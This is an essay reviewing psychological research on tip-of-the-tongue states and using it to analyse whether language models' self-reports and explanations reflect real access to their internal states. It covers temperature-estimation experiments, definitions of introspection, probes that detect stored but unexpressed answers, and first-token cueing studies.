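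People's expectations about what they should know also affect how many TOTs they report. *Examining the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon with Scalar Judgments* (Claxton, 2023) describes a 1996 study by Widner, Smith and Graziano in which people reported more TOTs when told that a set of general knowledge questions was easy than when told it was difficult. Their feelings of knowing didn't change. The instructions can't have added words to anyone's memory, so they must have changed either the feeling or people's willingness to report it. Someone who can't answer a supposedly easy question may prefer to say that the answer is on the tip of their tongue. The researchers presented the study as one about how social expectations affect reports, and it doesn't show that the instructions produced a real feeling. The whole field has this problem, because self-report is the only measure of a TOT.

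### Is the partial information real?

Since Brown and McNeill, supporters of direct access have pointed to what people can say about a missing word, especially its first letter. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, asked whether people in a TOT state have more of this information or only think they do.

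How much better people seem to know the first letter during a TOT depends partly on how one counts. Suppose people have 100 TOTs and volunteer a first letter in 50 of them, correctly in 10. They also fail to answer another 100 questions without having a TOT, and volunteer a first letter for 10 of those, correctly in 2. They give the correct letter for 10% of the questions with a TOT and 2% of those without, so they are correct five times as often with a TOT. But they also volunteer five times as many letters with a TOT, and 20% of the letters they volunteer are correct in both conditions.

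Most earlier studies used the first measure, according to *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, co-written by Cleary. Huebert and colleagues used the second. They asked college students 80 general knowledge questions with one-word answers. When students couldn't answer, they said whether they were in a TOT and gave any partial information they had, such as the first letter, the number of syllables or what the word sounded like. Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* reports that in one experiment people volunteered partial information five times as often when they were in a TOT as when they weren't, but the information was no more accurate.

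That comparison leaves one possibility open. People who aren't in a TOT may volunteer only the letters they are surest of, which would make their accuracy look good. In further experiments, Huebert and colleagues therefore made everyone guess the first letter and say whether they knew it or were guessing. Scientific American gives averages across several experiments:

| | In a TOT | Not in a TOT |
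|---|---|---|
| First letter correct | about 11% | about 8% |
| Thought the first letter was correct | 58% | 7% |

People in a TOT were only slightly more accurate about the word's first letter than people who were not, but they were about eight times as likely to believe they had it right. Another experiment found a similar illusion about a detail of the context in which the word had appeared. In these experiments, people in a TOT who named a first letter were usually wrong, even though such a report sounds like partial recall of the word.

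The researchers suggest that psychologists may have reversed cause and effect. Something sets off the feeling of closeness, which then makes people search harder and report whatever they find. People may also lower their standard for reporting, or guess common first letters. Cleary told Scientific American that one possible trigger for the feeling is familiarity with the question itself. She compares TOTs to déjà vu, in which people also have a strong sense of familiarity and look for a reason for it.

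This reversal is a problem for Koriat's account as well as for direct access. Koriat holds that fragments produce the feeling, whereas on this proposal the feeling produces at least some of the fragments. Both could be true if a few initial associations create a feeling that prompts a longer search. A correlation between TOTs and the amount of partial information can't distinguish between these possibilities.

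An accuracy of 11% is hard to reconcile with the 71% that Koriat and Lieblich found for first letters. Part of the difference may come from which TOTs researchers count. Brown and McNeill scored guesses only when the student had found the word or accepted it as the one they were after. A person who never knew the word can't have a real memory of its first letter, so including such cases lowers the average. The materials matter too. Claxton notes that rates of correct partial information vary widely between studies, and that researchers have often not established how well people would do by guessing. Huebert and colleagues' results show that TOTs can occur with almost no real knowledge of the word's form, though Koriat and Lieblich's participants seem to have had a good deal of it.

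### The TOT heuristic

The false first letters may be part of a wider bias. People in a TOT tend to judge that the missing word has qualities that would make it easy to process or remember. In 2015, Cleary and Claxton called this the TOT heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people use the feeling as evidence about a word they can't inspect.

In their experiments, people first saw words that differed in how easy they were to read. Later, when people couldn't recall one of these words, they were more likely to say that it had appeared in darker or larger type if they were in a TOT. But easily readable words were no more likely to produce a TOT later, so being in a TOT did not indicate how the word had been printed. People in a TOT also judged the missing word to be more common in the language. According to Claxton, TOTs also bias decisions unrelated to the word, such as whether to gamble.

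Claxton then asked people to rate the strength of each TOT from 1 to 10. The stronger the feeling, the more inclined people were to say they had seen the word earlier in the experiment, and their judgments of the colour of its type shifted too. The bias did not depend on how easy the words had actually been to process.

The heuristic could also explain correct partial information. If people in a TOT assume that the word is common, they may guess a common first letter, which is more often right. Claxton points out that such educated guessing could make TOTs look like partial access. It might account for the small advantage of 11% over 8%, though it isn't needed to explain why people felt so sure.

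### What TOTs still predict

TOTs are still some evidence of what people know. The *Introduction and History* chapter concludes that they strongly predict whether people will pick the right answer from a set of alternatives. Scientific American cites earlier research in which people picked correctly 55% of the time after a TOT and 42% of the time after other failures to recall. In *The phenomenology of real and illusory tip-of-the-tongue states* (2000), Schwartz and colleagues also found that people were more likely to recognise the answer after a strong TOT than after a weak one.

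The inferential view can explain this accuracy, but Koriat's explanation does not easily apply here. In his experiment, the feeling was accurate because nearly nine out of ten reported letters were correct. In Huebert and colleagues' experiments, the letters were mostly wrong, so TOTs must predict recognition because of other evidence. That evidence could be familiarity with the topic, since people who know a topic tend to know its vocabulary. It could also be a weak signal from the target itself, which these results don't exclude.

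Pournaghdali and colleagues measured a different benefit in 2025. People who had failed to recall a famous person's name or the answer to a general knowledge question rated their TOT and their feeling of knowing, took a recognition test and then said how confident they were in their choice. The researchers measured the sensitivity of this confidence, meaning how well it distinguished correct choices from incorrect ones, regardless of how confident people were overall.

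The analysis used a form of signal detection theory, which treats a judgment as a comparison between a noisy internal signal and a threshold. This separates sensitivity from a general readiness to say "I'm sure". Confidence distinguished right from wrong choices better when people had been in a TOT or had a strong feeling of knowing. If a TOT only inflated confidence, people would have become surer of both right and wrong choices without getting better at telling them apart. But a person who knows an actor's films could both have a TOT for his name and judge the options well, so the result does not identify what causes the feeling.

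Oliver, Li and colleagues (2019) challenge the cue-familiarity account more directly in *Neither Cue Familiarity nor Semantic Cues Increase the Likelihood of Repeating*. If a familiar question is enough to produce a TOT, making a definition more familiar should make a TOT for the same word more likely to recur, but it did not. Cues to the word's meaning did not make recurrence more likely either, although on the accessibility account related information should strengthen the feeling. In earlier work, the same group traced recurring TOTs to faulty retrieval of a word's sounds, which neither kind of cue would change.

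The result limits the cue-familiarity account more than it refutes it. A TOT recurs only if the person again fails to retrieve the word and again feels close to it, and familiarity is supposed to affect only the feeling. Definitions of words people already know may also be so familiar that another exposure adds little, whereas *river* in a newly learned pair starts out much less familiar. Still, anyone who explains everyday TOTs by the familiarity of the question has to explain why extra familiarity made no difference here.

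### Mixed accounts

In 1999, Schwartz reviewed the evidence for each view and concluded that TOTs arise through both direct access and inference. Work on how sounds affect word-finding supported direct access, while experiments with repeated cues and imaginary animals supported inference. These experiments also changed the feeling without changing retrieval, which fitted his proposal that different processes produce the feeling and retrieval.

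Schwartz and Metcalfe (2011), in *Tip-of-the-tongue (TOT) states*, treated retrieval as direct access and the TOT feeling as a separate judgment. That judgment can be based on a correct first letter, a familiar question or a list of films. The target may therefore help cause some TOTs but not others, and a person's report of being in a TOT doesn't show which kind it is.

Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Tip-of-the-Tongue State Etiology*, call this kind of theory the metacognitive-heuristic model, in which clues accumulate and together determine whether a TOT occurs. The clues include the familiarity of the cue, the amount of related information and how easily that information comes to mind. They also include *perceived* partial information about the target, a term broad enough to cover the false first letters.

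Although they favour this approach, Cleary and Schwartz also suggest a newer possibility, that a TOT can result from unresolved competition between candidate words. Koriat and Nussinson similarly describe a definition as first activating many words that roughly fit it. These words interfere with retrieving the right one while strengthening the feeling that it is about to come to mind. The student trying to recall *sextant* might feel close to an answer because *sexton*, *sextet* and *sextant* are all active and none has been selected. The target would then help to cause the feeling, but so would the other two, and the feeling would not indicate which word was right.

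## What would count as access in a model

Psychologists who reject direct access still think people draw on evidence inside their own heads. On the inferential view, the man on the plane felt close to the name because the face was familiar and the films came to mind easily. A passenger in the next seat could hear him list the films but couldn't tell how familiar the face seemed. Inference is therefore compatible with internal access, since a person can infer something about their own memory from signals that nobody else has.

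Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, attributes such feelings to rules of thumb that people apply without intention or awareness, noticing only the result. He contrasts judgments based on experience with judgments based on information. If the man had reasoned that he must know the name because he had seen a dozen of the actor's films, he would have been relying on information, and anyone who knew how many films he had seen could have reached the same conclusion.

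### Three routes to the same report

Take the model that answered "sextant" and then said it had first considered "astrolabe". That statement could have come about in three ways.

- **Reading the state.** Activations representing the astrolabe built up before the answer. When the model generates its explanation, its layers draw on those activations, which cause the word "astrolabe" to appear. This corresponds to direct access.
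- **Inferring from internal cues.** The activations carry some sign of a close contest, such as nearly equal scores for two possible answers, but the explanation doesn't draw on anything that identifies the rival. The model fills in "astrolabe" because it is the likeliest rival. This corresponds to a TOT that comes from a familiar face.
- **Reconstruction.** The model uses only the question, the answer and general knowledge of navigation. This corresponds to the passenger in the next seat concluding that the man must know the name.

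The difference would show if a researcher could change the activations and leave the text alone:

| What happened inside the model | Report from reading | Report from internal cues | Report from reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival was the quadrant | Names the quadrant | Probably names the astrolabe | Names the astrolabe |
| No rival, and no sign of a contest | No rival | No rival | Names the astrolabe |
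| No rival, but signs of a contest | No rival | Probably names the astrolabe | Names the astrolabe |

The bottom row is the model's version of an illusory TOT, in which the cue is present without the thing it usually indicates. A single explanation may also mix the routes. For example, the model might report the astrolabe from direct access and then reconstruct the reason for dropping it.

"Reading the state" means only that the activations representing a state affect the model's report through some path inside the model. This doesn't require an inner observer. J. T. Hart proposed something like one for people, a monitor that inspects memory and detects whether an item is there. *Knowing and the feeling of knowing* (2005) objects that we would then have to explain how the monitor knows.

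*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) suggests how human memory might detect a stored item without retrieving it. In a key-value memory, each item has a key, which works like an address, and a value, which is the content. A search compares a query with the keys, so a strong match could indicate that something is stored even if the content isn't retrieved. Most standard models of memory have no separate keys and can't check for an item without retrieving at least part of it. Key matching could also explain false feelings of knowing, because a familiar cue might strongly match the wrong keys.

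Such a match is hard to classify because it belongs to the stored record, as the direct-access view requires, but it isn't the word itself and can mislead like any other cue. The difference between reading a state and inferring it from internal cues is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how closely the signal follows what the report describes. Reconstruction differs more sharply from both, because it uses only information that a reader of the text would also have.

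### The lightweight definition

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection. A self-report counts if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. It counts even if the link is indirect and an outsider could find out the same thing. This definition follows a philosophical tradition that holds that people understand their own minds in much the same way as they understand other people's.

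Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two cases. In one, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. A charitable reader could match other steps to things the model did. For example, the rhyme scheme of the opening lines did influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating how people describe writing, so they don't count the report as introspection.

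The other case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The program divides every token's score by the temperature $T$ before it turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If one token's score is 2 points higher than another's, it is about 55 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.5 but less than 4 times as likely at 1.5. The text therefore becomes less predictable and stranger as the temperature rises. People have no such setting, so a model can't copy a human report of one. Training can't supply the value either, because the user can set a new one for each conversation.

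When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They had more success when they told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the result. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, noted that this was simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". These examples are illustrations and don't measure accuracy, and some other answers were wrong. But where the answer was right, the causal chain was clear. The temperature affected the sentence's style, and the model's reasoning about that style led to its report, which counts as introspection on the lightweight definition.

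The model's judgment of its temperature is also reconstruction, since the model relied on a sentence that anyone could read. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that a model judging this way could mistake another system's state for its own if that system wrote the text. Philosophers often hold that introspection can't go wrong like this, since someone who feels a pain can't discover that it was somebody else's. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that any model can take over another's conversation, which is partly why they asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single response. That makes a mix-up less likely, but the judgment still relies on public evidence.

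Zakharova also argues that language models lack a persistent subject to do the introspecting, and that a definition based on self-monitoring would include many self-regulating systems that plainly don't introspect. The first argument matters for whether a model has self-knowledge, but less for whether an explanation carries information about the computation that produced an answer, because activations could affect the explanation even without a persistent subject.

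### Doing better than an outsider

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a thought experiment to object to the lightweight definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. His report satisfies the definition because his body temperature caused the reading and the reading caused his report, but he hasn't introspected.

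Under a stricter proposed test, a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process that is more reliable than any that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The reason for the test is practical, since asking the model has no advantage if an outsider can learn as much from the same text.

Some limit on the outsider's resources is necessary because a model's activations depend only on its internal settings and the text it has received. Anyone with a copy of the model and the complete text could recompute all of them, so nothing in a model is private in the way people take their thoughts to be. An outsider lacks either the model itself or the time and computing power to analyse it.

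*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model's internal states encode the quantity, the model can use those states, and an observer who knows only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it. The paper compares this to hunger, which you can notice without watching yourself but others must infer from how you look or what you tell them.

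Whether a model has privileged access can depend on which observer it is compared with. Suppose a model reports how much weight it gives to price when choosing between products. An observer who sees only that report can't check it, but one who can give the model many more choices can estimate the weight from what it picks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in such a case the model has privileged access compared with the first observer but not the second. Under the cost rule, the result would also depend on how many choices the second observer needed.

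### The temperature experiment

Song and colleagues repeated the elephant test more systematically with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They suspected that the models were judging how creative a sentence was, which depends on the request as well as the temperature. They therefore asked for a sentence, a factual sentence or a crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They tried every combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

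The request affected the models' reports far more than the temperature did. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

In a second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at low temperatures (0.5 or below) and high temperatures (1.5 or above), and compared three kinds of judgment. A model judged the temperature of a sentence it had just written, a sentence from an earlier run of the same model, or a sentence by a different model. If the first kind drew on anything internal, it should have been the most accurate. It was no more accurate than judgments by other models, and none of them beat guessing.

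Reports at chance level also fail the lightweight definition's accuracy condition, so the experiment doesn't provide a clear case of a report that meets one definition but not the other. It shows that the success of Comșa and Shanahan's examples depends on how the request is worded.

Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because the program applies it after the last layer and the value never appears among the activations. Internal cues could still help. A model's activations determine how probable each token was before the program picked one, and a run of improbable tokens suggests a high temperature. An outsider could only estimate those probabilities, but the models showed no sign of using this advantage. A model that can't report its temperature might still be able to report a rival answer, which could be present in its activations.

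### Registering a state as one's own

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria that a report must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness, and illustrates most of them with an example of a report that doesn't meet the criterion.

The first requirement is accuracy. The second, grounding, is that the report depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may say so only because training taught it to. The third, internality, is that this influence not run through the model's own earlier output. The temperature case fails this requirement. A model that starts writing obsessively about one subject may notice the obsession after a few sentences, but a reader could notice it from the same text.

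Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, with a hypothetical model. A researcher stimulates activations that push the model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer to that question would, and the push makes the next word "love". The report meets the other three criteria, since it is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model never represented the state as a thought before producing the word. Lindsey therefore requires an internal representation of the state itself, something like "a thought about love". He looks for indirect evidence of such representations by asking models whether they notice an unexpected thought, since a push towards "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

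Singh and colleagues put most weight on a similar requirement, second-order computation, which represents something *about* the model's own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They also require privileged access, but they don't consider it sufficient, because everything a language model does uses its hidden activations. For example, a model uses internal representations of sentiment when it judges whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection.

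They compare this to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. As a counterexample, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule might detect real alterations reliably, but it might not contain any representation of them.

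The definitions disagree on several cases. The papers discuss only some of these combinations, and the other entries follow from their definitions.

| Case | Lightweight definition | Better than an equally cheap outsider | Lindsey's four criteria | Second-order demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging temperature correctly from one's own sentence | Yes | No | No | No |
| An urge to write "love" completes "I am thinking about" | Yes | Yes, if an outsider would need costly analysis | No | No |
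| Working out internally what one would answer, then reporting a feature of that answer | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear | No |
| A threshold alarm that reports altered activations | Yes | Yes, if an outsider would need costly analysis | Unclear | Not shown by accuracy |

The third case is doubtful by Song and colleagues' standard because an outsider could ask the model the question and look at the answer, perhaps with no more computation. Singh and colleagues accept that such a model has privileged access, but they don't consider this access second-order, because the model computes an answer in the ordinary way and then reads a feature off it.

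None of these definitions matches the distinction between direct access and inference in the TOT debate. Suppose the inferential view is right about the man on the plane, and he would have felt just as close to a name he had never learned. Then by Lindsey's standard, his report that he knows the name isn't grounded in the stored name, although a report that the face is familiar would be grounded in the familiarity. Yet his feeling is clearly about his own memory, which is the kind of content Singh and colleagues look for. The "love" report, by contrast, comes directly from the state it describes, but the model has no representation of being in that state.

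This makes the second-order demand too strong for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether the astrolabe competed with the sextant needs a report that depends on that competition, whether or not the model also represents the competition as a fact about itself. The demand matters more for claims that a model monitors its own processing, the kind Singh and colleagues examine. They admit they have no direct test for such monitoring. As indirect evidence, they suggest checking whether the supposed self-representation responds to different kinds of abnormal processing, whether the model uses it to hedge or correct itself, and whether it can be separated from the cue that triggers it. For instance, a signal that activations have been altered should not appear when they are large for some other reason.

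### The argument from tip-of-the-tongue states

The human debate suggests a simple argument about models:

1. People in a TOT are often right that they know the word, but their being right doesn't prove that they have direct access to it.
2. Models' self-reports are in the same position, because a correct report could come from reading the state or from another route.
3. Therefore, the accuracy of a model's self-report doesn't prove that the model has access to the state it describes.

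The first premise is well supported, since a feeling based only on familiarity and related facts would also usually be right. Even a supporter of direct access can accept it, because some TOTs could still come from the target even if their accuracy doesn't prove that they do.

How much accuracy proves depends on how often the other routes would also succeed. Suppose a correct report $A$ came either from reading the state ($R$) or from reconstruction using the visible text ($V$). Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

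$$\frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(V \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(A \mid V)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(V)}$$

If reading gives a correct report 95% of the time and reconstruction 90%, one correct report raises the odds in favour of reading by only about 6%. If reconstruction would succeed just 5% of the time, the same report multiplies the odds by 19. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of reading when someone with only the text could guess the answer. Accuracy about something the text doesn't reveal is stronger evidence of an internal source, though that source might still be a cue.

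In the first premise, "access" means direct access to the stored word. The inferential view denies that people have such access, but it doesn't deny that they use internal signals. If "access" in the conclusion means the use of any internal source, the first premise doesn't support the conclusion. The TOT evidence is a reason not to assume that an accurate report comes from reading the state directly. The possibility that a model used only the text needs separate support, which the temperature experiment provides for one kind of report.

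### Are models in the same position?

The main objection to the second premise is that the two kinds of report are claims about different things. Someone in a tip-of-the-tongue state claims that a word is in memory, which an experimenter can check with a recognition test. A model that explains its answer is making a claim about what caused it. A recognition test can't settle that, and even a complete list of what was active inside the model wouldn't show which items affected the answer.

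The explanation about the astrolabe contains both kinds of claim. The claim that the model represented the astrolabe before answering is about a state, and the comparison with TOTs works well for it. The claim that the model rejected the astrolabe *because* it is less exact is about a cause, and is more like people's explanations of their own choices, which Nisbett and Wilson famously studied in the 1970s. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a model's ability to predict its own behaviour and its ability to describe the internal workings that produce it, and a model could be good at the first but bad at the second.

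This objection weakens the analogy but not the case for caution. Psychologists can measure how accurate TOT reports are, but usually nobody can say how often a model's explanations are right. It is also less clear what cue would reveal a cause, because familiarity is a natural sign of knowledge, while a plausible-seeming cause needn't be the one that operated.

Researchers can check a model's reports about what caused its choices if they trained those causes into the model themselves. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 invented characters. One was Gregor Samsa, who might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. Five random weights determined each character's preferences, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. They then asked the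 model in separate conversations to report the weights.

| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. The model learned to make the choices before it could report the weights behind them, and its reports later became accurate without any training on reporting. Atkinson and colleagues count an accurate report as introspection only if it is also grounded, and they treat a shared cause of the choice and the report as evidence of grounding. In further tests on 32 pairs of trained models, they measured which parts of each model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns were more alike in accurate reporters (average similarity 0.34, where 1 means identical) than in inaccurate ones (0.08). Models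 can therefore report accurately on the causes of their choices, and those reports can share machinery with the decision. But these reports described standing preferences instilled by training, which falls short of explaining how a model reached one particular answer.

A different objection is that models learned to talk about minds from human text. People also learn the phrase "tip of the tongue" from others, but they don't need examples of other people's TOTs to have one. A model has seen an enormous number of people describing how they thought of something, and Lindsey notes that this shows it how to act like an introspective agent. Reconstruction is therefore a more serious rival explanation for a model's report than for a person's, which strengthens the argument's conclusion. Imitation can be detected where models and people differ, as when Gemini described reading its poem aloud, but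 a plausible human-sounding account of choosing between two instruments is harder to identify as imitation.

A TOT is also felt, and Schwartz uses the term for the feeling itself, so someone can correctly report being in a TOT even if the word they are looking for doesn't exist. No one has established a counterpart in models. *Before the Word* (2026), a study of how small language models fail to produce names, compares these failures with TOTs only as a pattern of outcomes, in which a model fails to name something but succeeds on a related selection task. It doesn't measure a feeling of knowing or claim a shared mechanism.

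This is a good reason not to say that models have TOTs, but the argument doesn't require that they do. It concerns what a correct report reveals about its cause, which we can ask about a thermometer reading as well as a feeling. Without the feeling, though, a model's report has one less thing to be right about. We still learn from a person's illusory TOT that they felt close to a word, but if a model's story about the astrolabe turns out to be false, we may have learned only that the story was a likely thing to write.

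Finally, researchers can examine models in ways that psychologists can't examine people. Koriat couldn't inspect or remove a stored word, so he had to infer the source of a feeling from experiments that separated the feeling from memory. Singh and colleagues point out that a language model's computations are fully observable. A researcher can also keep the visible text the same, alter the activations and see whether the model's report changes. If it does, reconstruction from the text can't be the whole explanation. If the report also names the competing answer that the alteration introduced, the model has detected more than signs that two answers were close.

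## When a model holds an answer it does not give

A language model could fail to retrieve something it has stored without having anything like the feeling people have in a tip-of-the-tongue state, so the failure and the feeling need separate evidence.

### Stored but not produced

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters store facts that they don't express. They asked each model about 1,700 questions with a single, hard-to-guess answer, such as the author of a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They scored every answer in several ways. External scores used only output probabilities, such as how likely the model was to generate the answer. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to judge from the model's activations whether an answer was right.

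Their measure of knowledge compares every correct answer $a$ to a question with every wrong one $w$. For a scoring method $S$, it is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(w)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

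One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |
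| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | 0.002 |

The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer by hand, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share fell to 7.2% when they also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

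This works like a recognition test, because someone has to supply the answer before the probe can score it. The activations contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but the model may never use that information.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counted as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might be asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

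The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, they still failed on 11–12%. Models trained to reason this way used a chain of thought to recover 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but only 5–20% of those that weren't encoded.

The definitions account for part of the gap, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. The definitions can't explain why rare facts were so much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% from obscure ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from obscure ones.

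### One correct token

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often find the word after hearing some of its sounds. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave a similar cue to 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. In English, this token averaged three to four characters. Their main results exclude single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

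The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. For 13 of the 16 models, it corrected between 40% and 50%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. It also made some correct answers wrong, from 4.2% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 37.2% in the smallest model. A random token in the same position lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points, and a neutral opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference.

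One objection is that the cue gives away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still guess Paris from the letter P. James and Burke could disguise their cues as a pronunciation task, but a model's cue is the start of its own answer.

Sok and colleagues first checked whether the right answer's first token was among the model's candidates, which they defined as the most likely first tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. They also had the model continue from each candidate, and counted an error as repairable if any continuation gave the right answer.

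| Llama 3.1 model | Right start among candidates? | Share of errors | Repaired by the cue | Repaired by some candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 43% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 57% | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | 41% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | No | 59% | 44.6% | 22.6% |

When the model's candidates already included the right start, the cue only selected it. Otherwise, the cue corrected many more errors than any choice among the candidates could. Guessing from the cue alone doesn't fully explain this advantage, which was about 8 points when the start matched only one answer in the dataset, but 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers shared the start and the model also had to use the question.

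The researchers also had the two Llama models try each question 16 times with a chain of thought and no cue. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors on questions that the model got right in at least one of these attempts, compared with 27–34% of the errors on other questions. This difference is less clear-cut than the one James and Burke found between people in a TOT and people who didn't know the answer, as one would expect if the token works partly as a hint.

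Their most direct test, the crossed-cue control, used questions for which the right first token was not among the model's candidates. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer, so each token was the right cue for one question and a wrong cue for the other. They compared cases in which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities.

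| Model | Changed its answer after the right cue | Changed its answer after the wrong cue | More confident after the right cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models gave up their original answers about as readily when cued with a wrong start as with the right one. But in 60–67% of cases, where chance is 50%, they continued more confidently from the right start, concentrating their probability on fewer tokens. If a model recognises the right start in a share $r$ of cases and is at chance in the rest, it will favour the right start in $r + (1-r)/2$ of cases. Under this assumption, the models recognised the right start in 20–33% of cases.

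The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B look for the answer unaided by trying 36 possible first characters and choosing among them by its own scores. Accuracy improved little, because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

### A strong wrong start or a weak right one?

Sok and colleagues call the TOT a "motivating analogy" and don't claim that people and models share a mechanism. Asking whether their results look more like blocking or incomplete activation therefore goes beyond what they claim.

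In the Volvo question, BMW seems to block the right answer, as *sexton* does. A model that has started a wrong answer also tends to finish it, which can keep it from an answer it would otherwise give. When Sok and colleagues started Llama 3.1 8B's replies with the model's most likely wrong token, its accuracy on one set of trivia questions fell from 66.3% to 51.7%.

However, some start always wins in a model, so a wrong start winning isn't enough to show blocking. The probabilities add up to one, so a strong rival reduces the right start's share even if it doesn't affect that start's score. The blocking hypothesis also requires that the target would have come to mind without the rival. That is plausible when the right start was a close second. But in 57–59% of the two Llama models' errors, the right start wasn't among the candidates. Removing the winner there would often let another wrong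 start through, so those errors look more like incomplete activation.

*Before the Word*, a small study published in November 2026, also points that way. It gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects. It then compared objects that a model could match to the right description but couldn't name with similar objects that it did name. The researcher copied the activations produced by a description into a prompt that didn't describe anything, and measured how much this raised the probability of the object's name. The increase was about 5 to 12 times smaller for objects the model had failed to name. The paper concludes that information about the name was reduced but not absent, which is what incomplete activation would predict.

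The evidence is thin, with 15 to 34 matched pairs of objects per model. Copying the activations for a whole description is also close to giving the model the description itself. When the researcher copied them from only the last position, halfway through the layers, the effect nearly disappeared. A second measure compared activations for the description with activations for the name, and showed no significant difference between named and unnamed objects. A third barely detected the names. The researcher also tested whether a model represents a description and its paraphrase less consistently when it can't name the object. The results differed between models, and the one apparent deficit wasn't robust.

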